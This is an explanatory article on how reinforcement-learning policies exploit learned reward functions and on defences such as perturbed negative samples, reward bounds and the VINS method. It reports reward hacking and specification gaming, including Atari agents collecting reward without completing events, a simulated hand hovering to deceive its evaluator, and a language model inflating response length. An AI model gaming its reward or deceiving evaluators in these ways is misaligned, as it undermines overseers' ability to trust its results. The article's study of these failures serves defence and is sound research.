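# Negative samples and soft reward bounds as defences against exploitation of learned reward functions

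## Learned reward functions and how a policy exploits them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For many other tasks, such as cleaning a table or answering a question helpfully, nobody has a formula for the reward, so engineers fit a model, usually a neural network, to recordings of good behaviour or to human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. This model is called a learned reward function, or a reward model when it scores a language model's responses. It only approximates the true reward, which is what the designers want to maximise, so a program that optimises it can learn behaviour that scores highly but that the designers would reject. Researchers have proposed several changes to the reward function that aim to prevent this.

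### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated task called PickCube, in which a robot arm with two fingers has to grasp a cube. The start and goal positions vary between attempts. At each time step the arm is in a *state* $s$, a list of numbers such as the joint angles, the opening of the gripper and the position of the cube. The arm takes an *action* $a$, a command to its motors, and moves to a new state $s'$. The *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule for choosing actions, and gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a single number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For example, it might be 1 at each step when the fingers hold the cube and 0 otherwise.

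A policy that looked only at the next reward would never reach for the cube, because reaching earns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 50 steps from now adds about 0.61 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

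The *value function* gives the return that a policy can expect on average. One version, $V^\pi(s)$, starts from a state; another, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, starts from a state and a first action, after which the policy takes over. Values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other, and the *Bellman equation* expresses that agreement:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

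Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The *critic* is a network that estimates these values. In many algorithms, each update to the critic adds the reward for one step to the discounted estimate for the next step, and moves the estimate for $(s,a)$ towards that sum. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The critic can learn this way before an attempt ends, but an error in the reward for one state also spreads backwards into the value of every state from which the arm can reach it.

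For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. The learned reward function usually scores the response once, when it is complete.

### Where a learned reward comes from

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an expert's demonstrations, say a few hundred successful grasps, recorded as sequences of states and actions with no rewards attached. The algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain why the expert acted this way. Many methods in this family train a second network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and use its output as the reward. This adversarial training can be unstable, and it requires the policy to keep acting in the environment. Azad and colleagues avoid it by using a reward that depends on how often the expert visits a given combination of state and action. In both approaches,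 the demonstrations contain hardly any failures, so they do not show directly what reward a bad grasp should receive.

*Preference comparisons* supply a different kind of evidence. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was closer to the goal. They turned the answers into a reward function with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\sigma^1, \sigma^2$ for the clips. The model puts the probability that a person prefers the first clip at

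$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, it is 50%; if the first is larger by 1, it is about 73%; if the first is larger by 3, it is about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Reward models for language models commonly use the same formula, with two responses to one prompt instead of two clips.

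Comparisons can show which of two behaviours is better, but they provide little information about how large a reward should be. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect the comparison when the clips have the same length. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out that a pair worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a pair worth 10 and 100. They treated the scale of the learned reward as arbitrary and rescaled the reward periodically.

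*Behavioural cloning* uses demonstrations without any reward. It trains the policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state, as an ordinary prediction problem. This works well with ample data, but the policy copies actions without regard to where they lead. If the gripper drifts slightly off the recorded paths, the policy has no example to follow, its next action is a little worse, and the errors accumulate. A cloned policy also cannot do much better than the expert it copies. The reason to accept the risks of a learned reward is that a policy trained on one can do much better. In the Atari game Pong, the expert whose play Ibarz and colleagues used lost by 8 points on average, while their agent, which learned a reward from comparisons and then optimised it, won by about 19.

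### Which inputs the reward function has to score

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed dataset, while *online reinforcement learning* trains it on behaviour that the policy generates. This difference determines which inputs the reward function has to score.

In offline training those inputs are the states and actions in the dataset, plus any artificial ones that the engineers add. A very wrong score for any other input never enters the calculation directly, although the critic may still have to estimate values for actions that the dataset lacks, and neural networks tend to overestimate these. In online training the inputs depend on the policy. Each update changes which states the arm visits, and eventually some of them are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data that shaped the reward function. An update that raises the learned reward also makes whatever raised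 it more frequent, whether that is a firmer grip or a mistake in the reward function. Online optimisation is therefore in effect a search for the most overestimated rewards that the policy can reach. Azad and colleagues recommend their own learned reward mainly for offline use because an exploring agent can meet unfamiliar inputs whose rewards are too high.

### What counts as exploitation

A policy *exploits* a learned reward function when the learned reward rises during training while the true reward stagnates or falls. Many authors call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

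A policy can exploit even a moderate error in a learned reward function. Suppose the reward function for the cube correctly gives 1 per step for holding it but wrongly gives 0.7 per step when the gripper hovers just above it. Suppose also that, from the hovering position, the arm needs fifty steps of careful adjustment at reward 0 to get a grip. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering forever has a return of 70, while going for the grip has a return of about 61 because the rewards for holding the cube are discounted by the fifty-step delay. The best policy under this reward function therefore hovers, even though hovering gives less reward per step than holding the cube.

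Observing exploitation requires a measure of the true reward that plays no part in training. In games, the score provides one. Research on language models mostly substitutes a large "gold" reward model, which labels the data for a smaller "proxy" reward model. The policy then trains on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures exploitation as the gap between the two models' scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion. Because the gold model is itself a learned reward function, such experiments show departures from the gold model rather than from what people want.

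In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, on an unmodified learned reward and used another language model to judge its responses. The reward kept rising while the judge preferred the responses less and less often. After one pass through the data, the judge chose the trained model's answers over those of the model it started from in 0.37% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, where an unchanged model would score 50%. Average response length had more than doubled.

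The two curves do not show whether the error comes from wrong labels or from poor generalisation. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which led the human evaluator to believe it had succeeded. The labels were wrong, so a reward function that reproduced them perfectly would have been wrong too. The paper lists poor generalisation as a separate source of error, in which the labels are right but the reward function extends them badly to new inputs. Artificial training examples and limits on reward size address errors of generalisation but do little when the evaluator is deceived.

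### Frozen reward functions in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues encountered the generalisation problem in 2017. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, so that people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour, but in one variant they collected them all at the start. They called this "offline" training of the reward predictor, though the agent still learned online. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so volleys repeated the same sequence of events endlessly. They reasoned that the states an agent visits change as it learns, so a predictor trained on early data captures only part of the true reward.

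A year later Ibarz and colleagues tested the point more directly, on nine Atari games. In their standard procedure, the reward model and the agent trained side by side for 50 million steps, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. Those comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, so the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest. They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than under the standard procedure in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the learned reward rose steeply as the game score collapsed.

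*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such incidents, describes what the agents did in three games. In Hero, the reward model rewarded attacks that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave reward too early, when the agent moved as if to grab a key but didn't grab it. In Private Eye, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect. Ibarz and colleagues attribute these errors to timing. The learned reward generally agreed well with the game score over 1,000 steps but less precisely over 25 steps, so an agent could collect the reward for an event without completing it.

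Bad labels cannot explain this, because in these runs a program generated the comparisons from the actual game score. Training was also regularised with a penalty on the square of the predicted rewards, which discourages large values, and with random noise on the input images. The noise did not change the labels, so it taught the model to give a slightly altered image the same reward as the original. The evidence is limited, since the published curves show one run per game and six of the nine games had no comparable collapse, but it establishes that a reward function can fit its data reasonably well and still fail under a new agent.

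Collecting new labels during training mostly solved the problem. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When they kept collecting comparisons, people or the labelling program could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's play. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, accordingly listed feedback during training first among their proposed remedies. This remedy does not help someone with a fixed set of demonstrations and no expert left to ask. For distributional shift in general, Leike and colleagues wrote that a principled solution was unclear, and suggested stopgaps such as widening the training distribution. An incident on the same public list shows what can happen when that distribution is narrow. A classifier trained on images of a finished task rewarded a robot arm for pushing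 an object onto a marker. The arm found an unusual pose that the classifier scored as certain success while the object was still off the marker, because the negative examples had included no failure of that kind.

Engineers create perturbed negative samples, which are artificial failures made in advance, by adding random noise to the training inputs. They then train the reward function to give each noisy copy a lower score the further it is from its original. The reward should then fall as a policy drifts away from the data.

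One way to bound rewards is to penalise those above a threshold while training the reward function. Another is to compress the trained function's outputs, for example with clipping or a sigmoid, before the policy trains on them. Both methods limit how much a policy can gain from a mistaken score, but they do not correct the score.

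## Why reward estimates fail away from the training data

The argument for perturbed negative samples and reward bounds is that a learned reward can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Its value on those inputs depends on the network's architecture and how engineers trained it. Neither is necessarily connected to the true reward, so a policy can find inputs that score too high. This argument is sound in outline, but it does not establish how large the errors are, and some exploitation does not depend on unfamiliar inputs.

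### What the data leave open

Suppose the gripper stays within 30 centimetres of the table in every PickCube demonstration, and a reward function $\hat r$ fits the demonstrations perfectly. Let $g$ be any function that equals zero below 30 centimetres and takes arbitrary values above. Then $\hat r + g$ also fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it might give a gripper at 40 centimetres a reward of −5 or 500. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the difference, because the gripper stays below 30 centimetres in those too.

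Trained models show the same ambiguity. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An *explicit* reward model adds one linear layer to a language model and computes the reward from the hidden representation, the model's internal vector for the prompt and response. An *implicit* reward model has no extra layer, and its reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same loss and the same comparisons between solutions to maths problems. On held-out solutions from that dataset, both kinds picked the better one 97% of the time. On a second maths benchmark with differently worded solutions, the explicit models were right 99% of the time and the implicit models 52%, close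 to the 50% expected from guessing.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of model learns. Training an implicit model raises the probability of the particular tokens in the preferred response, which can lower the reward of a paraphrase that uses other tokens. An explicit model depends on hidden representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The training comparisons did not favour either kind.

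No training method can recover information that the data lack. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) formalises this as a lower bound on *regret*, the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. The proof constructs a set of situations, each with two actions, where the data give only weak evidence about which action is better. Reversing the answer in one situation changes the probabilities of the possible datasets so little that even an ideal statistical test would be wrong at least a quarter of the time. So for every learning method there is some true reward under which its expected regret is at least $S/4$, where $S$ is the regret of a learner that gets every situation wrong. The bound still holds when artificial samples are added to the training data, because they can only change which mistakes the learner makes, for example by leading it to underestimate unfamiliar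 options instead of overestimating them.

### How neural networks extrapolate

Training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others. Mathematicians know a good deal about which ones are likely for *ReLU networks*, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its output changes linearly within each one. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there, so from that point the output changes at a constant rate.

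*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100% as inputs move far enough in almost any direction. Classifiers turn one score per class into probabilities, and the gaps between those scores keep growing. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, regardless of how well they perform on familiar data. It requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. A learned reward function has a single output, which likewise grows without limit in any direction where its final slope is positive. Hein and colleagues add that no technique working only on the classifier's outputs can identify these inputs. By the same reasoning, clipping a finished reward function reduces a mistaken reward of 500 just as much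 as a deserved one.

The theorem does not give the distance at which it starts to apply. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied behaviour closer to the data and proved that, along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value at a distance proportional to $1/\epsilon$. The proof assumes training with squared error in the *neural tangent kernel regime*, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitesimal steps. Their experiments suggest that ordinary networks of various depths and widths also become nearly linear almost immediately outside the range of the data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there explained more than 99% of the variation.

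Beyond its training data, a ReLU network extends the trend it learned, even where the true function doesn't follow it. In the experiments, this failed for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. It worked for linear functions only when the training data covered every direction from the origin.

The final slope may point upwards or downwards, so neither result shows that rewards far from the data are too high. The danger is an upward trend that continues past the point where it should have stopped. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In most of the recorded attempts the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward rose as the spoon moved in that direction. The reward kept rising beyond the mouth, and the trained policy moved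 the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Training on enough attempts from behind would have shown where the trend reverses.

Both theorems have limits that matter for reward functions. A robot's joint angles have a maximum, and pixel values lie between fixed bounds, so a policy cannot move arbitrarily far along a line. The Transformer networks behind language models also contain operations, such as attention, that neither theorem covers, so the evidence for those models has to come from measurement.

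### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Razin and colleagues measured how often their reward models ranked two responses correctly, averaging over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some reward models were trained on general chat and others on mathematics. "Changed wording" covers test sets with similar content in a different form, such as paraphrases and translations. "New domain" means a different kind of task, such as mathematics or code for the models trained on chat.

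| Reward model | Familiar data | Changed wording | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, trained on chat | 75% | 67% | 62% |
| Implicit, trained on chat | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Explicit, trained on mathematics | 97% | 99% | 51% |
| Implicit, trained on mathematics | 97% | 52% | 52% |

Both kinds fell to chance accuracy when they moved from mathematics to other domains. But accuracy does not always decline with distance from the training data. The implicit chat models did better on mathematics and code than on familiar chat data, perhaps because the mathematics and code comparisons are easier.

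Small changes to the text can also make reward estimates fail. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the best reward models from a standard benchmark on versions of its texts, altered in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. In the original benchmark's mathematics questions, correct solutions always put the answer in a box and incorrect ones always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below 50%.

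Wu and colleagues reduced the damage by training a reward model to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. On the benchmark's difficult chat questions, this cut the average loss of accuracy from 17 to 9 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions by 4 points. The method relies on a slightly altered text being as good as the original, whereas perturbed negative samples rely on a slightly altered input being worse, and which of these is true depends on the alteration.

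These tests use texts that researchers chose rather than texts that a policy found by optimising the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a reward model while a policy was being trained against it. The reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, and the policy was a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers compared all 25,600 answers sampled during training with an answer key that the judge had never seen. The estimated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, because the judge tended to undervalue correct answers rather than overvalue wrong ones. The model was small, the run was short and the questions had definite answers, but the result shows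 that a changing policy does not always find overestimates to exploit.

### Maximisation favours overestimates

A reward function whose errors average out to zero can still mislead a policy that maximises it. Suppose that $n$ options all have a true reward of 0, and that the learned reward of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A typical option scores about 0, but the best score is on average about 1.5 among 10 options, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. All of that score is error, and it grows with the number of options the maximiser examines. Longer training and wider exploration have a similar effect to raising $n$, although a policy in training does not list its options like this.

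This effect alone produces disappointment rather than collapse. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) analyses a learned reward $r = r^* + z$, where the true reward $r^*$ and the error $z$ are independent and normally distributed. If both have mean zero, the expected true reward of an option with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_{r^*}^2}{\sigma_{r^*}^2 + \sigma_z^2}\, r$$

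where $\sigma_{r^*}^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the two variances. When they are equal, half of any increase in the score is real. Choosing higher scores never lowers the expected true reward, so this model cannot explain why the true reward often falls in practice. In one of the paper's two experimental set-ups, it did fall for nearly all of the learned rewards, which its authors take as a sign of more complicated errors.

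One such complication is that errors are often larger for options that the data cover poorly. Suppose the $n$ worthless options are joined by one good option, with a true reward of 2 and enough data to make its score exact. The good option has the highest score 79% of the time when $n$ is 10, 10% of the time when $n$ is 100, and practically never when $n$ is 1,000. Across these three cases, the average true reward of the top-scoring option drops from 1.6 to 0.2 to 0, while its average learned reward climbs from 2.1 to 2.5 to 3.2. The Atari agents showed this kind of exploitation, and here it occurs without any extraordinary individual error. It gets worse if the error distribution has heavier tails, which make enormous errors more common.

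The example also shows why lowering the rewards of poorly covered options can help. If the reward function subtracts 2 from the score of each worthless option, the good option wins 97% of the time even against 1,000 of them.

### Low training error and high regret

Because optimisation changes which responses the policy produces, good predictions on the training data do not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A short calculation shows how much coverage a guarantee would require. Consider a choice among finitely many responses, where response $y$ makes up a share $P_0(y)$ of the training data and the learned reward has an average absolute error of $\varepsilon$ on those data. The error on any single response, weighted by its share, cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. A policy that picks the response with the highest learned reward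 therefore satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_y P_0(y)}$$

If the average error is 0.01 and every response makes up at least 10% of the data, the policy loses at most 0.1 in true reward. If some response makes up only 0.1% of the data, the bound rises to 10, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy can lose the whole range even with an average error of 0.01. A response that makes up 0.5% of the data can have a true reward of 0 and an estimated reward of 1, which adds only 0.005 to the average error. If the best response has a true reward of 1 and an estimated reward of 0.999, the policy picks the worthless one. A language model has vastly more possible responses than any training set contains, so most of them never appear in the data.

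One remedy is to reweight the existing data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model after every few policy updates, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved on the baseline methods in summarisation and chatbot training. But reweighting adds no new comparisons, so it does little for responses unlike any in the data.

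Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove how much a single comparison can harm a trained policy. They study methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, so the reward is implicit in the policy. In their example, there are three options with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the best options account for more than half of the data. Even so, for any dataset size of two or more comparisons, there is at least a 10% probability that the trained policy earns over 0.15 less than the best policy available to it.

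The 10% matches the probability that a rare, worse option appears exactly once in the dataset and wins that comparison. An option that should appear once on average appears exactly once with a probability of at least 37%. If its true reward is 1 lower than its rival's, it has a 27% chance of winning the comparison under the Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying the two gives about 10%, and a bigger dataset doesn't change this if the option becomes proportionally rarer.

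Rashidinejad and Tian call this *Type I reward hacking*, where a bad option with little data looks good and the policy adopts it. In *Type II reward hacking*, a good option with little data looks bad and the policy abandons it. They prove that even if a policy starts as the best available, Type II can make it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Many of the methods they analyse penalise moving away from the starting policy, but this prevents neither type.

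The established remedy for Type I is *pessimism*, which means deliberately underestimating options that the data cover poorly, but it can cause Type II. Suppose one of the poorly covered options in the earlier example has a true reward of 3. It scores higher than the well-covered option, which is worth 2, 84% of the time. Subtracting 2 from its score, the correction that dealt with the worthless options, reduces this to 16%. Both perturbed negative samples and penalties on high rewards can have this effect.

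Because the sign and location of an error matter, overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy will perform. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several studies in which a reward model's ranking accuracy correlated poorly with the performance of the language model trained with it. Some incorrect rankings are harmless or even help training. The paper proposes accuracy measures that weight each mistake by its likely harm. These usually predict performance better, though the correlation can still be weak.

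### When the wrong feature fits the data

A reward function can learn the wrong thing altogether. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always to the right during training, and agents confused running right with getting the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the corresponding mistake in a learned reward *reward confusion*. It is a form of *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. One possible objection to lowering a reward function's scores far from the data is that a confused reward function is wrong everywhere, so lower scores would reduce the effects of the confusion without correcting it.

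Tien and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, and it supports the objection only in part. They trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons, generated from the true reward, for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. The reward functions ranked between 93% and 98% of unseen pairs correctly, but policies trained on them succeeded in only 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%, 99% and 97%. The failing policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures.

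In the reaching task, the failing policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, and the reward function had learned this correlation. The error hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but it grew with speed, and at the policy's speeds, far beyond those in the data, it outweighed everything else. Mistakes in the preference labels produced the same pattern. On the training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean ones, but they were further from it on the states that the policy went on to visit.

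Reward estimates can also fail on familiar inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about food from the feeding robot's inputs, the policy trained on the learned reward moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the information was restored. Without that information, the reward function received the same input whether the spoon at the mouth was full or empty, so it had to give both the same score.

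Reward estimates can fail even with full coverage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a problem with three states in which the best policy passes through a state with reward −1 to reach a state with a large reward $M$. The comparison labels reflect what each state leads to, so the reward function that fits them best gives the intermediate state a high score, as if it were valuable in itself. A policy that maximises this score stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step, even though the comparisons connect all three states.

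Negative samples can therefore help with the spinning arm, because its speed differs measurably from the speeds in the data, but not with the empty spoon or the costly state. A bound on rewards would limit what the arm gains by spinning faster, but it would not correct a policy that collects a moderate reward at every step, like the gripper that hovers above the cube. Even for the spinning arm, the penalty for leaving the data has to be reliable. Tien and colleagues added such a penalty during policy training, using a second network that learned to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the training data. The policy exploited the combined reward too, and performed even worse than it had without the penalty.

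## Values that fall with distance from the demonstrations

Engineers can make the function that the policy maximises fall as the policy moves away from the data, instead of adding a separate penalty for leaving the data as Tien and colleagues did. *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* (Luo, Xu and Ma, 2019; presented at ICLR 2020) introduced this idea in a method called *Value Iteration with Negative Sampling* (VINS). VINS uses a fixed reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches its goal, so the learned function that could mislead the policy is the value function. Azad and colleagues later applied the idea to a learned reward, with an exponential decay in place of VINS's linear one.

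### What the expert's route implies

Luo and colleagues study robot tasks in which each action has a single, predictable result. They do not discount future rewards, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps left to the goal, or −8 if the goal is eight steps away. The demonstrations provide these values for the states that the expert visits. In other states the expert's value is undefined, because any behaviour there would be consistent with the demonstrations. A network trained only on the demonstrations extrapolates to those states, often wrongly.

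Luo and colleagues infer that a state close to a demonstrated one but missing from the demonstrations probably has a lower value, because otherwise the expert would have gone there. They illustrate this with a grid where the expert never enters the top or bottom few rows, however many demonstrations it gives, because no optimal route to the goal passes through them.

The inference fails when several routes are equally good. Suppose the goal is five cells to the right of the start and five cells up, and the agent moves one cell at a time. There are 252 shortest routes, each ten steps long. An expert who always goes right first and then up visits 11 cells, but the other 25 cells in the square also lie on shortest routes. When the expert is two cells to the right of the start, it has eight steps left. The unvisited cell directly above is seven steps from the goal, so it has a higher value than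 the visited cell below it.

This mistake is harmless if the agent starts where the expert did. The next cell on the expert's route is also seven steps from the goal, so an agent that undervalues the alternative still arrives in ten steps. The mistake is harmful if the expert took a detour, because lowering the value of every unvisited state also steers the agent away from the shortcut. The inference is therefore more useful as a reason to stay near the demonstrations than as an estimate of what other states are worth.

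### The definition and the policy it produces

Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of states that the expert can visit, $V^{\pi_e}$ the expert's value function, and $\Pi_{\mathcal U}(s)$ the state in $\mathcal U$ nearest to $s$. Luo and colleagues call a value function *conservatively extrapolated* if

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} V^{\pi_e}(s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal U \\ V^{\pi_e}(\Pi_{\mathcal U}(s)) - \lambda\,\lVert s - \Pi_{\mathcal U}(s)\rVert & \text{if } s \notin \mathcal U \end{cases}$$

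with an error of at most $\delta_V$ in either case. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how steeply the value falls with distance. In the grid example with $\lambda = 1$, the unvisited cell gets a value of −9, one less than the visited cell below it, although its true value is −7.

The policy combines this function with two other models, both trained on the demonstrations. One is a behavioural cloning policy $\pi_{BC}$, and the other is a dynamics model $M(s,a)$ that predicts the next state. The policy considers actions within a distance $\zeta$ of the cloned action and picks the one whose predicted result has the highest value:

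$$\pi(s) = \underset{a:\ \lVert a - \pi_{BC}(s)\rVert \le \zeta}{\arg\max}\ V(M(s,a))$$

In practice, it tries a number of random variations on the cloned action.

Suppose the gripper has drifted 2 centimetres to the left of the demonstrated path, and $\lambda$ is 3 per centimetre. If it continues parallel to the path, it reaches a state whose nearest demonstrated neighbour has a value of, say, −7, so the state itself has a value of −13. If it also moves 1 centimetre back towards the path, the state it reaches has a value of −10. The policy therefore corrects the drift, even though no demonstration contains a correction.

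A movement back to the expert's path is itself an unseen action, because the expert never needed it. Luo and colleagues therefore expect no benefit from extrapolating $Q(s,a)$ conservatively, which would lower the movement's score merely because it is unseen. They advise penalising unseen states but not unseen actions. Azad and colleagues nevertheless perturb both states and actions.

A $Q$ function learned from demonstrations may also be unable to rank actions. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a function that doesn't depend on the action can fit every demonstration perfectly. VINS avoids this by ranking actions according to their predicted results. The dynamics model could also learn to ignore actions, but the goal varies between demonstrations, so the expert takes different actions from the same position.

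### Training on noisy copies of states

Training cannot enforce the definition at every unvisited state, so VINS enforces it at random ones near the demonstrations. It takes a demonstrated state $s$, adds Gaussian noise to get a perturbed negative sample $\tilde s$, and minimises

$$\mathcal L_{ns} = \mathbb E\left[\left(\bar V(s) - \lambda\,\lVert s - \tilde s\rVert - V(\tilde s)\right)^2\right]$$

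Here $\bar V$ is a slowly updated copy of the value network, which keeps the targets stable. Nobody has to label the noisy state, because its target is the original state's current value minus $\lambda$ times the distance between the two states. A second loss, $\mathcal L_{td}$, applies the Bellman equation to the demonstrated transitions. VINS minimises $\mathcal L_{td} + \mu\,\mathcal L_{ns}$, where $\mu$ sets the weight of the negative samples.

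Luo and colleagues took negative sampling from research on *word embeddings*, which represent words as lists of numbers. Text shows which words occur together but has no labelled examples of words that don't, much as demonstrations contain no failures. Negative sampling creates these examples by pairing words at random, then trains the model to score real pairs above random ones. Every random word pair gets the same label, whereas the VINS target depends on how far the noise moved the state.

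The definition uses the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, while the loss uses the distance to the state from which the noisy copy was made. Luo and colleagues argue that the two distances are usually similar. If the demonstrated states form a thin curve or surface in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to it, so the original state is close to being the nearest demonstrated state.

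This argument's strength depends on the number of dimensions. If the noise is equally large in all $d$ coordinates and the demonstrated set has $k$ dimensions, on average a share $k/d$ of the noise's squared length lies along the set. For a single straight path in a 25-dimensional space, this share is 4%, and the noisy copy's distance from the path is typically about 98% of the noise's length. In three dimensions, the share is a third and the distance is about 82%. Noise along the path can also move a copy closer to the goal, where its value should be higher, and the negative-sample loss then lowers the value of states that the Bellman loss is raising.

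The robot experiments provide little support for the perpendicular argument. Luo and colleagues removed less relevant coordinates from the states, so there were fewer directions in which the noise could leave the demonstrated set. In the pushing task, for example, the value function received only the positions of the block and the arm, and the noise affected only the arm. They also scaled the noise in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance in the demonstrations, so the coordinates that varied most got the most noise and any that never changed got none.

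Luo and colleagues also doubt that Gaussian noise makes sense for camera images. Adding noise to the pixels makes the picture grainy but doesn't move the arm any further from the demonstrated path. They suggest perturbing a learned representation of the image instead.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy that starts on a demonstrated state stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrated states at every step. They also prove that if each of the expert's steps improves the value by at least $\rho$, the policy takes at most $2|V^{\pi_e}(s_0)|/\rho$ steps from the starting state $s_0$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of a demonstrated state with a value close to zero, meaning one that is almost at the goal. With a reward of −1 per step, $\rho$ is 1, so the policy needs at most twice as many steps as the expert.

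One assumption is that the agent can recover from small deviations. Whenever it is within a distance $\varepsilon_0 \le \varepsilon$ of a demonstrated state, some action within $L_c\varepsilon_0$ of the expert's must bring it to within $c\,\varepsilon_0$ of the demonstrated set, for a fixed $c$ below 1. A robot that has fallen off a cliff has no such action, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot deal with this case. The value function doesn't help the robot avoid the fall either, because it depends on the distance from the path but not on the direction. If the expert walked along the edge, positions 1 centimetre over the edge and 1 centimetre inland get the same value.

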